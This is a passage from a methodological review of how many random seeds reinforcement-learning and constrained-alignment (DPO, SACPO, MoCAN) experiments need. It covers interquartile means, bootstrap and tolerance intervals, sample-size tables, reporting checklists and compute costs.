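Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) carried out a larger re-examination in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*. They studied Atari 100k, a benchmark that gives an agent two to three hours of play on each of 26 video games. Most earlier papers had used three or five runs per game. Agarwal's team ran five well-known algorithms 100 times each on every game, then drew smaller sets of these runs to see what a typical paper would have reported.

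Papers usually summarised results on this benchmark by averaging the runs on each game and taking the median of the 26 averages, with scores scaled so that random play counts as 0 and an average human as 1. The median varied so much that a reliable result needed 50 to 100 runs. It was also biased. For an algorithm called SPR, the expected median with five runs was 0.03 higher than with 100 runs, more than a third of SPR's improvement of 0.08 over a competitor.

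Some differences between papers came from scoring rules rather than seeds. The published result for an algorithm called CURL used a rule similar to reporting the best test score instead of the final one. DER, an older algorithm, scored far above that result when Agarwal and colleagues applied the same rule to it.

They recommend three tools for summarising a few runs on many tasks. Suppose an agent has four runs on each of two games, scoring 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5 on the first and 0.6, 0.8, 1.0 and 9.0 on the second.

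The **interquartile mean** pools all eight scores, discards the lowest and highest quarters, and averages the rest. That leaves 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.8, with a mean of 0.575. The ordinary mean is 1.6, almost entirely because of one score of 9.0. If that score had been 1.2, the ordinary mean would have been 0.625 and the interquartile mean would not have changed. On Atari 100k, the interquartile mean needed far fewer runs than the median to detect a given improvement.

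The **stratified bootstrap** gives a confidence interval for this summary. A program draws four scores from each of the two games' four, with repeats allowed, and calculates the interquartile mean of the new set. It repeats this thousands of times. Drawing separately for each game keeps the games equally represented. On Atari 100k, the intervals were too narrow with three runs per game, but with ten they contained the true value about as often as they should.

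A **performance profile** shows the whole spread. For $M$ tasks with $N$ runs each, it plots the share of scores $x_{m,n}$ above every possible threshold τ:

$$\hat{F}(\tau) = \frac{1}{MN}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}[x_{m,n} > \tau]$$

The symbol $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. In the example, five of the eight scores are above 0.45 and two are above 0.9, so the profile falls from 62.5% to 25% between those thresholds. If one method's profile is higher than another's everywhere, that method is better at every threshold, but in practice the profiles often cross.

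Agarwal and colleagues also calculated the chance that one method beats another on a randomly chosen task. On Procgen, a set of 16 games, with ten runs per game, several published improvements had only a 50% to 70% chance of beating the methods they were meant to improve on, and one had a 40% to 50% chance. Agarwal and colleagues advise against tests that sort results into significant and not significant, because readers tend to mistake a non-significant result for proof of no difference. Colas and colleagues give the same warning but recommend Welch's t-test, so the two papers disagree more about which statistics to report than about how to interpret them.

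### When the bad runs matter

An interquartile mean can exclude the runs that a safety study is meant to find. In the earlier invented example, five constrained models had average costs of −1.4, −1.1, −0.9, −0.8 and 0.2 against a limit of 0. Dropping the lowest and highest gives an interquartile mean of −0.93 but excludes the only model that exceeded the limit.

In *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning*, Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2023) trained DQN, a widely used algorithm, on simple simulated tasks and saw rare but catastrophic failures in nearly all of them. Some agents in a lunar-landing game flew off into space, and some in a cliff-walking task learned to jump off the cliff immediately. They consider the interquartile mean, which averages the middle half of the scores, most useful across a collection of tasks, where it reduces the influence of games that are trivial or nearly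 impossible. Within a single task, it discards the worst runs, which can hide the algorithm's faults.

On one task, about 5% of DQN runs did very badly. An experiment with ten runs would miss these failures about 60% of the time, and one with five runs would miss them 77% of the time. The team would then overestimate average performance and report error bars that are too narrow. Patterson and colleagues needed about 20 runs to describe the variation on this task and 30 to estimate the average accurately. They conclude that five runs are too few for strong claims in almost all cases, and that even 30 can be too few when the results are very skewed.

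They recommend tolerance intervals when the behaviour of individual agents matters. The tolerance interval in the earlier five-run example assumed a bell curve. Using the ranked scores themselves avoids that assumption but requires more runs. It takes at least 46 runs to have 95% confidence that the range from the lowest to the highest score contains at least 90% of all possible runs. A cost limit concerns only high costs, so 29 runs are enough for the highest observed cost to be an upper bound for 90% of runs at the same confidence.

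### Twenty seeds of safe reinforcement learning

The work in this literature most similar to constrained alignment trains agents to maximise reward under a cost limit. *CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026) introduced eight such tasks that run entirely on a GPU. In one, a robot has to reach goals without entering hazard zones. In another, a six-legged robot has to walk while keeping certain feet off the ground. The simulator's peak speed was 25 to 180 times that of the standard benchmark, depending on the task, which made repeated training practical.

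They trained eight methods with 20 seeds each on the easiest version of every task, for a total of 1,280 training runs. The methods included unconstrained reinforcement learning, standard λ updates and the PID-controlled λ updates described in the previous section. With three seeds, the confidence bands overlapped for most of training, and the ranking of the methods was unclear.

Dividing half the width of each 95% confidence interval by the average score gives a measure of uncertainty that can be compared across tasks. Averaged over the tasks, methods and both scores, this figure was about 90% with two seeds, 40% with three and 22% with five, and it fell more slowly after that. With ten seeds, it was about 5% on the two easiest tasks and still about 30% on the three hardest.

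On two tasks, Reacher Reach and Point Push, the intervals were wider with 20 seeds than with three. The first three runs happened to give similar results, and the next 17 varied more. An interval based on three runs is calculated from their spread, so it cannot show that they were unusually similar.

If scores followed a bell curve, the interval from three runs would be narrower than the one from 20 only about 3% of the time. The CRAX figure for each task averages 16 intervals (one for reward and one for cost for each of eight methods), so a reversal is even less likely unless one or two intervals dominate the average. Rare failures are a more plausible explanation, because most sets of three runs would miss them and look consistent, as with DQN.

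Tomilin and colleagues used ten seeds for their main results because the gains from using more than five were small on most tasks. This is reasonable for estimating averages, but going from five seeds to 20 should still cut the width of a confidence interval by more than half. Whether the extra precision justifies the additional runs depends on how close the methods are to each other or to the limit.

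The main results complicate the account of damping λ. On the easiest tasks, PID control led to fewer violations during training than standard updates wherever either method violated the limit. Across all three difficulty levels, however, the final agents trained with standard updates met the limit in 23 of 24 task versions, compared with 19 for PID control. These figures count task versions rather than training runs, so they do not give a satisfaction rate across runs.

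### Why the recommended numbers differ

The highest recommended number of seeds comes from Jordan, White and colleagues (2024), in *Position*. They ran each of eight algorithms about 334,000 times on each of 14 simple tasks and treated the results as the truth. They then simulated smaller studies with 10 to 1,000 seeds and checked how often the bootstrap intervals for the overall scores contained the true values.

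The intervals became reliable only with 10, 50 or 100 seeds per algorithm per task, depending on how the tasks were weighted. The paper's text and a figure caption disagree about which weighting needed 100. Even reliable intervals could be too wide to be useful. With 100 seeds and equal weights, their average width was 0.15 on a scale of roughly 0 to 1. When several algorithms performed similarly, identifying the best one could take hundreds or thousands of seeds.

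These numbers apply to a harder problem than most papers address. Jordan and colleagues required the intervals for all eight algorithms to be correct at the same time, and different algorithms were best on different tasks. The table compares the questions behind the recommendations.

| Study | What the runs had to show | Runs per method and task |
|---|---|---|
| Colas and colleagues | One large difference between two variants on one task | 10 |
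| Agarwal and colleagues | A valid interval for the interquartile mean over 26 games | 10 |
| Agarwal and colleagues | A precise median over 26 games | 50 to 100 |
| Patterson and colleagues | The average of one method that fails 5% of the time | About 30 |
| Jordan and colleagues | Valid intervals for eight methods at once over 14 tasks | 10 to 100 |
| Tomilin and colleagues | An average score to within about 22%, on typical tasks | 5 |

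The advice on the bootstrap looks contradictory for the same reason. Colas and colleagues advise against using it with fewer than 20 runs on a single task, while Agarwal and colleagues accept ten runs per game when pooling 260 scores from 26 games.

### What carries over to language models

The basic statistics apply to any kind of training, so three language models can produce similar results by chance, just as three robots can. The specific numbers of runs transfer less well because they depend on how much results vary and how often training fails.

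DPO results probably vary less between seeds than reinforcement-learning results do. A reinforcement-learning agent usually starts from a random network and collects its own data, so a bad early move can keep it from collecting useful data later. DPO runs all start from the same capable checkpoint and learn from fixed pairs. However, the failed fine-tuning runs described earlier show that runs can still fail from a good starting point.

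If all the runs start from the same Alpaca-7B model, the claim is also narrower, because their spread shows only how much the method's results vary from that starting point. In the jailbreak experiments of Chang and colleagues, differences in pretraining mattered more than the safety-training seed.

The stratified bootstrap needs the most care. On Atari 100k, researchers train separate agents for each game, so a bad run on one game doesn't affect scores on the others. But they normally test the same language model on every task, so a bad training run may lower all its scores. Resampling each test separately would mix scores from different models and treat these related drops as independent.

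Suppose each training run shifts a model's scores on all $M$ tests by the same amount, with standard deviation $\sigma_{\text{run}}$ across $N$ runs, and there is no other noise. The variance of the overall average and the variance that the stratified bootstrap would estimate for large $N$ are

$$\frac{\sigma_{\text{run}}^2}{N} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{\sigma_{\text{run}}^2}{MN}.$$

With 26 tests, the interval would be about five times too narrow. Resampling whole models, with each model's scores kept together, fixes this. But a team with three models then has only three units to resample and loses the advantage of pooling many tasks.

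Constrained alignment papers typically use one or two datasets, so they have few tasks to pool, and averaging over them could hide that a model exceeds the limit on one. Performance profiles are easier to apply here because they work with a single task. If the scores are average costs, the height of the profile at the cost limit is the share of training runs that exceed that limit. For the five invented models, that share is 20%, so the satisfaction rate is 80%.

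Testing a language model on a limited set of prompts adds a source of error that is largely absent in simulators. Agarwal and colleagues scored each trained agent on 100 new games, and Tomilin and colleagues used 128 episodes. More episodes are easy to generate in a simulator, whereas a language model team has to collect new prompts. The simulator also defines cost exactly, for example as contact with a hazard, which avoids the errors of a learned cost model.

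Computing time limits how many repeated runs are practical. A full run of one CRAX method on a simple task took 13 minutes on one GPU. At the training times for SACPO and MoCAN given earlier, however, 100 two-stage SACPO models would take about 200 hours on a machine with eight GPUs, and 100 MoCAN models would take about 1,500 hours on a single GPU. Many teams that can train such models could manage ten runs per setting, but not 100.

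### More seeds or better comparisons?

Jordan and colleagues argue that reinforcement-learning researchers should spend less effort ranking algorithms. They doubt that most teams will ever be able to do enough runs to rank methods reliably, and a benchmark can show that a method scored well without showing why. Of the 144 empirical papers they surveyed from NeurIPS 2022, 131 measured performance on benchmarks and only 51 included an experiment designed to explain how an algorithm works.

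They prefer controlled experiments, which they call scientific testing. In one, they compared ways of making an agent explore a small grid of rooms. They measured the final score and how close the agent's estimates were to the best possible values across the whole grid. Methods that restarted the agent in rarely visited places improved its behaviour over more of the grid, but no method came close to the optimum everywhere. These findings are more useful than a ranking to someone designing the next method.

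Even well-designed experiments need repeated runs. The grid experiment used 100 runs of each method, which was feasible because the task was tiny. When a team can do only one long run, Jordan and colleagues suggest saving the training state, trying each option briefly from that state, and resetting in between. A constrained alignment team could test two ways of updating λ like this, starting both from the same partly trained model and comparing the costs after a few steps. Both branches would share the random variation from earlier training, so the comparison would be more precise, but the result might differ for another partly trained model.

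Patterson and colleagues put more emphasis on running enough seeds, although they too warn against experiments whose only aim is a ranking. Adam White and Martha White worked on both papers. Patterson and colleagues also recommend pairing runs by seed, much as the earlier comparison of SACPO with Safe RLHF paired results by prompt. Both methods run under the same random conditions, and the analysis uses the difference between their scores for each seed. If the two methods' scores had equal spread and a correlation of 0.5 across seeds, pairing would halve the number of runs needed. In preference training, the two methods could share a data order and the same initial adapter weights, but it isn't clear that the same seeds would then favor both. In Li's corrected experiment with three seeds, the seed that gave DPO its lowest score gave SimPO its highest. A negative correlation like that would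 make a paired comparison less precise than an unpaired one, though three seeds are far too few to establish a pattern.

CRAX shows that both the number of seeds and the choice of settings can affect conclusions. Its 20-seed experiment exposed false agreement that no analysis of three runs could have detected. But lowering the limit on the size of each policy update from 0.3 to 0.1 raised the reward of three methods on Point Push from between 25 and 34 to about 81, enough to overtake a method that had been ahead of them. Running another hundred seeds at the original setting would have made the ranking more precise, but it would still have been misleading.

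For constrained alignment, the better use of computing time depends on the claim. A controlled comparison with few runs can show that a change to the λ update reduces overshoot, if the effect is large and appears from several starting points. To measure how often retraining produces a model that exceeds the cost limit, a team has to train many models. If one run in 20 fails, the team needs 14 runs to have a better than even chance of seeing at least one failure.

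## How many runs are enough, and what should a paper report?

Five to ten training runs are usually enough to roughly estimate a method's average cost or detect a large difference between two methods. Showing that at least 95% of runs meet the cost limit takes 59 runs, all of which must succeed. Three runs rarely support any of these claims unless the effect is several times the between-run standard deviation.

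### Estimating the average

If costs vary between runs in a roughly bell-shaped way, the 95% confidence interval for the average extends

$$h = t_{R-1}\,\frac{s}{\sqrt{R}}$$

on either side of the measured average. Here $R$ is the number of runs, $s$ is their standard deviation, and the multiplier $t$ falls from 4.30 with three runs to 2.26 with ten. The table gives $h$ in between-run standard deviations. The last column shows how often a range of one standard error on either side of the average contains the true value.

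| Training runs | Half-width of the 95% interval | Coverage of ± one standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9.0 | 50% |
| 3 | 2.5 | 58% |
| 5 | 1.2 | 63% |
| 10 | 0.7 | 66% |
| 20 | 0.5 | 67% |

The first few repeat runs narrow the confidence interval most. Going from three runs to five halves its width, but halving it again after ten runs takes 33 runs in total. Patterson and colleagues advise against reporting standard errors because a standard error is in effect a confidence interval with a low confidence level.

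The number of runs a team needs depends on how far the method's true average cost is below the limit. If it is one standard deviation below, ten runs give about an 80% chance that the whole interval falls below the limit. If it is only half a standard deviation below, the team needs 34 runs for the same chance.

These figures assume a bell curve, which can be a poor fit if even a single run collapses. Some intervals assume almost nothing about the distribution's shape, but they are very wide. In one of Patterson and colleagues' experiments, it took up to 1,000 runs to detect a difference using one such interval, the sample Bernstein interval, compared with 30 using a bootstrap interval.

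### Comparing two methods

The next table shows the smallest true difference that a t-test at the 5% level would detect 80% of the time, again in between-run standard deviations. The paired column assumes that both methods use the same seeds and that their scores correlate at 0.5 across seeds.

| Runs per method | Separate seeds | Paired seeds, correlation 0.5 | Correlation at which pairing starts to help |
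|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.1 | 3.3 | 0.58 |
| 5 | 2.0 | 1.7 | 0.31 |
| 10 | 1.3 | 1.0 | 0.14 |
| 20 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.06 |

To detect a difference of one standard deviation, a team needs 17 runs per method with separate seeds and 10 with paired seeds. However, pairing turns two groups of scores into one group of differences, which leaves less information for estimating the spread and so raises the t multiplier. The last column shows how strongly the paired scores must correlate before pairing narrows the confidence interval.

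In Li's corrected runs, the scores of DPO and KTO had a correlation of 0.85 over three seeds. Pairing the runs by seed lowers the standard error of the difference between them from 1.32 to 0.91 points, but it raises the t multiplier from 2.78 to 4.30, so the 95% interval widens slightly, from ±3.7 to ±3.9 points. Between DPO and SimPO the correlation was −0.98. With three seeds, a correlation has to exceed 0.997 in absolute value to be significant at the 5% level, so both correlations could be due to chance.

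Using the same seed for two methods may not give them the same random conditions. If one method initialises a larger adapter, it draws more random numbers before training starts. When a single seed controls everything, the two methods will then shuffle their data differently. Patterson and colleagues recommend separate seeds for separate sources of randomness. In preference training, this could mean one seed for the data order and another for initialising the adapter.

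Many readers compare methods by checking whether their confidence intervals overlap, which is a much stricter test than a t-test. With five runs per method and equal spreads, the intervals separate only when the measured averages differ by 2.5 standard deviations, while the threshold for a t-test is 1.5. A paper should therefore report the confidence interval for the difference between the averages.

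### Showing that the method is reliable

If all $R$ runs meet the limit, the one-sided 95% lower bound on the satisfaction rate is

$$p_{\text{low}} = 0.05^{1/R}$$

A method that met the limit in only 37% of runs would still meet it in three runs out of three about 5% of the time.

| Training runs | Lower bound if all meet the limit | Lower bound if one exceeds it |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 37% | 14% |
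| 5 | 55% | 34% |
| 10 | 74% | 61% |
| 20 | 86% | 78% |
| 59 | 95% | 92% |

A method whose runs meet the limit 99% of the time has only a 55% chance of passing the 59-run test, which requires every run to meet it. A team could instead plan 93 runs and allow one failure, which supports the same claim and raises the chance of passing to 76%. The team has to choose the plan in advance, because adding runs after a failure until the results pass would weaken the guarantee.

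Counting successes ignores how far each run is from the limit. If costs follow a normal distribution, a team can use those distances to get by with fewer runs. With ten runs, an average cost at least 2.9 standard deviations below the limit supports the claim, with 95% confidence, that 95% of runs meet it. The required margin rises to 4.2 standard deviations with five runs and 7.7 with three. But the rare collapses that matter most for reliability also make it doubtful that costs are normally distributed, so this method is weakest for judging the risk of collapse, which is where a safety team would most like to use it.

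### A worked example with five runs

In a hypothetical example, a team trains a model five times with an adaptive λ and a cost limit of 0, then tests all five models on the same 1,000 prompts.

| Run | Reward | Cost | Final λ | Meets the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.9 | −0.6 | 0.41 | Yes |
| 2 | 4.3 | 0.4 | 0.36 | No |
| 3 | 3.8 | −0.9 | 0.43 | Yes |
| 4 | 4.2 | 0.2 | 0.38 | No |
| 5 | 1.3 | −4.1 | 0.72 | Yes |

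The average reward is 3.5 and the average cost is −1.0. A paper that reported only these averages would make the method appear to meet the limit comfortably, although two of the five models exceed it. Run 5's low cost offsets theirs in the average. Without run 5, the average cost would be about −0.2 and the average reward about 4.1. Run 5 is the safest model by a wide margin, but its low reward suggests that it refuses far too much.

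The costs have a standard deviation of 1.82, which gives a 95% interval for the average from −3.25 to 1.25. The satisfaction rate is 60%, with a lower bound of 19%. Run 2 has the highest cost, at 0.4, and it exceeds the limit more clearly than run 4 does. If the standard error of each model's cost is 0.15, the interval for run 2 stays above 0, while the interval for run 4 runs from −0.09 to 0.49.

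A bootstrap can combine the uncertainty from runs and prompts, but it has to resample the runs first. It draws five runs from the original five, with replacement. It then draws 1,000 prompts, also with replacement, and uses the same prompts for every drawn run because the original runs shared their prompts too. It averages the costs and repeats the procedure thousands of times.

Suppose resampling only the prompts gives a standard error of 0.10 for the overall average. The interval would then run from −1.20 to −0.80, and the method would appear certain to meet the limit. Resampling runs and then prompts gives an interval from about −2.6 to 0.15, and nearly all of that width comes from the runs.

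Even the wider bootstrap interval is probably too narrow, as bootstrap intervals from so few runs tend to be. The t-interval allows for the small number of runs but assumes the results follow a bell curve, which run 5 makes doubtful. Both intervals include 0, so the five runs don't show that even the average meets the limit. With this much variation, estimating the average to within 0.5 would take more than 50 runs.

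Looking into run 5 would be a better use of the next few days than training 45 more models. Its final λ is far higher than in the other runs, so λ may have overshot late in training, and a plot of λ over time would show whether it did. The two failing runs have the lowest λ. If λ was still rising when they ended, longer training might fix them. If all five runs had ended with nearly the same λ, the training of the model itself would be the more likely cause.

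### What to report, and what NeurIPS requires

The table lists what a constrained alignment paper should report and compares it with the conference checklist from NeurIPS (2026).

| What to report | Reason | In the NeurIPS checklist? |
|---|---|---|
| What each ± varies, and whether it is a standard deviation, standard error or confidence interval | A ± over responses or gradings says nothing about retraining | Yes |
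| Reward and cost of every run | Averages can hide failures and collapses | No |
| λ over time in every run | It helps separate a badly set λ from other training problems | No |
| Number of settings tried for each method, baselines included | The best of many settings benefits from luck | Partly: how the team chose its settings, but not how many it tried |
| Rule for selecting the λ, checkpoint or run | Selection makes results look better than a typical run | Partly: only for hyperparameters |
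| Failed and excluded runs | Leaving them out raises the satisfaction rate | Partly: whether they used extra computing time |
| Evidence that the seed changes training | Identical runs look like perfect stability | No |
| Computing time per run and in total | Readers can judge whether repeats were affordable | Yes |

Reporting each run's result takes little space and lets readers calculate whatever statistic they need. It also shows when few runs score near the average. Patterson and colleagues trained 1,000 agents with the DQN algorithm to drive a simulated car up a hill. The average return was about −425, but the most common result was about −450, and a smaller group of agents scored around −250. NeurIPS sets no page limit for appendices, so a full table of runs can go there. But results that support a paper's main claims belong in the main text. For a claim about a cost limit, these include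 the satisfaction rate and the worst run.

Before training starts, teams should decide what counts as a failed run. A crash caused by faulty hardware is a fair reason to restart, but a collapse into empty responses is a result of the method. Patterson and colleagues note that animal-learning researchers often exclude animals that perform badly, because they know of genes that cause poor performance on particular tasks. They point out that reinforcement-learning researchers have no such knowledge to justify dropping bad runs, and neither do people who train language models.

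The selection rule matters most when a team has searched for λ. The usual remedy is to choose a setting with one group of runs, then retrain at that setting with new seeds and report only the new runs. Patterson and colleagues consider this a reasonable start, but object that the final interval ignores the chance that another search would have chosen a different setting. They propose resampling the runs at every setting, picking the best average each time, and reporting the mean and spread of these best averages. With ten runs at each of four values of λ, this takes 40 runs. The spread is informative, but selection still biases the mean upwards, so the retrained runs are a better source for the headline result.

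Patterson and colleagues write that "the seed is NOT a tuneable hyperparameter," but a team may still release its best run as long as the published average includes the others.

Checking that changing the seed affects training takes minutes. If two runs with different seeds end with exactly the same loss or the same weights, the seed probably had no effect, as happened in Li's uncorrected runs. Logging the first few training examples shows whether the data order changed. Training twice with the same seed is also useful, because any difference between those two models comes from the hardware or from randomness that the seed doesn't control.

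NeurIPS asks for more than many published papers provide. It asks researchers to explain how they calculated their error bars and selected hyperparameters, to disclose whether preliminary or failed experiments used additional computing time, and to consider whether testing a method "with a few runs" limits their claims. But they may answer "no" to the question about error bars if they explain that the experiments would have cost too much.

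One piece of the guidance works badly for small numbers of runs. NeurIPS prefers two-sigma error bars to a 96% confidence interval when researchers haven't checked that their errors are normally distributed. But if sigma is the standard error over three runs, those bars contain the true average only 82% of the time, even when the errors are normally distributed.

### What repeated runs cost

Li's whole study, with about 240 training runs, took about 235 GPU-hours and cost about $705 at $3 per GPU-hour. Most of the models were small. The 100 runs that compared variants of DPO at 1.5 billion parameters took 30 GPU-hours in total, while one DPO run with a 7-billion-parameter model took about six.

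Constrained methods need more compute, about 15 GPU-hours for each MoCAN model and 16 for each two-stage SACPO model, which Wachi and colleagues trained in two hours on eight GPUs. The table applies Li's price to all three, which probably overstates the cost of SACPO and MoCAN because their models were trained on older or cheaper GPUs.

| Training | GPU-hours per model | 5 runs | 10 runs | 59 runs |
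|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, 7B model | 6 | $90 | $180 | $1,062 |
| MoCAN | 15 | $225 | $450 | $2,655 |
| SACPO, two stages | 16 | $240 | $480 | $2,832 |

At these prices, cost hardly justifies training a 7-billion-parameter model only once at the setting that supports a paper's main claim. Repeating every setting in a sweep would cost much more, but it is seldom necessary. Evaluation also adds to the cost. It accounted for about a quarter of Li's GPU-hours, and using a commercial judge model would add fees for every additional run.

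The objection is stronger for methods that search for λ by training repeatedly. One C-DPO search took 15 rounds, and a proper repeat includes the whole search. If each round cost as much as one of Li's 7B runs, ten searches would cost $2,700, and 59 would cost almost $16,000. Human evaluation is also expensive to repeat, because people have to read every new model's responses. For the largest models, even a second run may be unaffordable.

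Repeats that use less compute can still measure some of the variation between seeds. A team using SACPO could keep one helpfulness model and repeat only the safety stage, which would halve the training compute but leave out any variation from the first stage. A team with a very large model could run ten seeds on a small one. That would reveal faulty code and frequent collapses, but Li's rankings changed with model size, so the small model's standard deviation would be only a rough guide to the large one's.

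### What a paper with one run can claim

Patterson and colleagues distinguish demonstrations, which show that something is possible, from scientific studies, which aim to explain how a method behaves. One training run can demonstrate that a method can produce a helpful model that meets the cost limit, provided the test is large enough and the paper gives an interval for that model's cost. It can't show that the method usually does so, or that training is stable.

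A paper with one run per method can still help readers judge a comparison by stating how much variation would undermine it. If two methods have the same between-run standard deviation σ, and we ignore evaluation noise, a measured gap $D$ between one run of each is significant at the 5% level only if

$$\sigma < \frac{D}{1.96\sqrt{2}} \approx \frac{D}{2.8}$$

A ten-point lead is therefore conclusive only if the between-run standard deviation is below about 3.6 points. Some of the DPO and fine-tuning experiments described earlier varied less than that and others varied more, so a ten-point lead by itself is promising but not conclusive. A two-point lead would need a standard deviation below 0.7 points.

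One model under the limit proves that a new method can succeed. Claiming that a baseline fails takes more evidence, because one baseline model over the limit shows only that the baseline can fail, and that model may have had an unlucky seed or badly chosen settings. A team that can do only a few extra runs might therefore do best to use some of them on the baseline.
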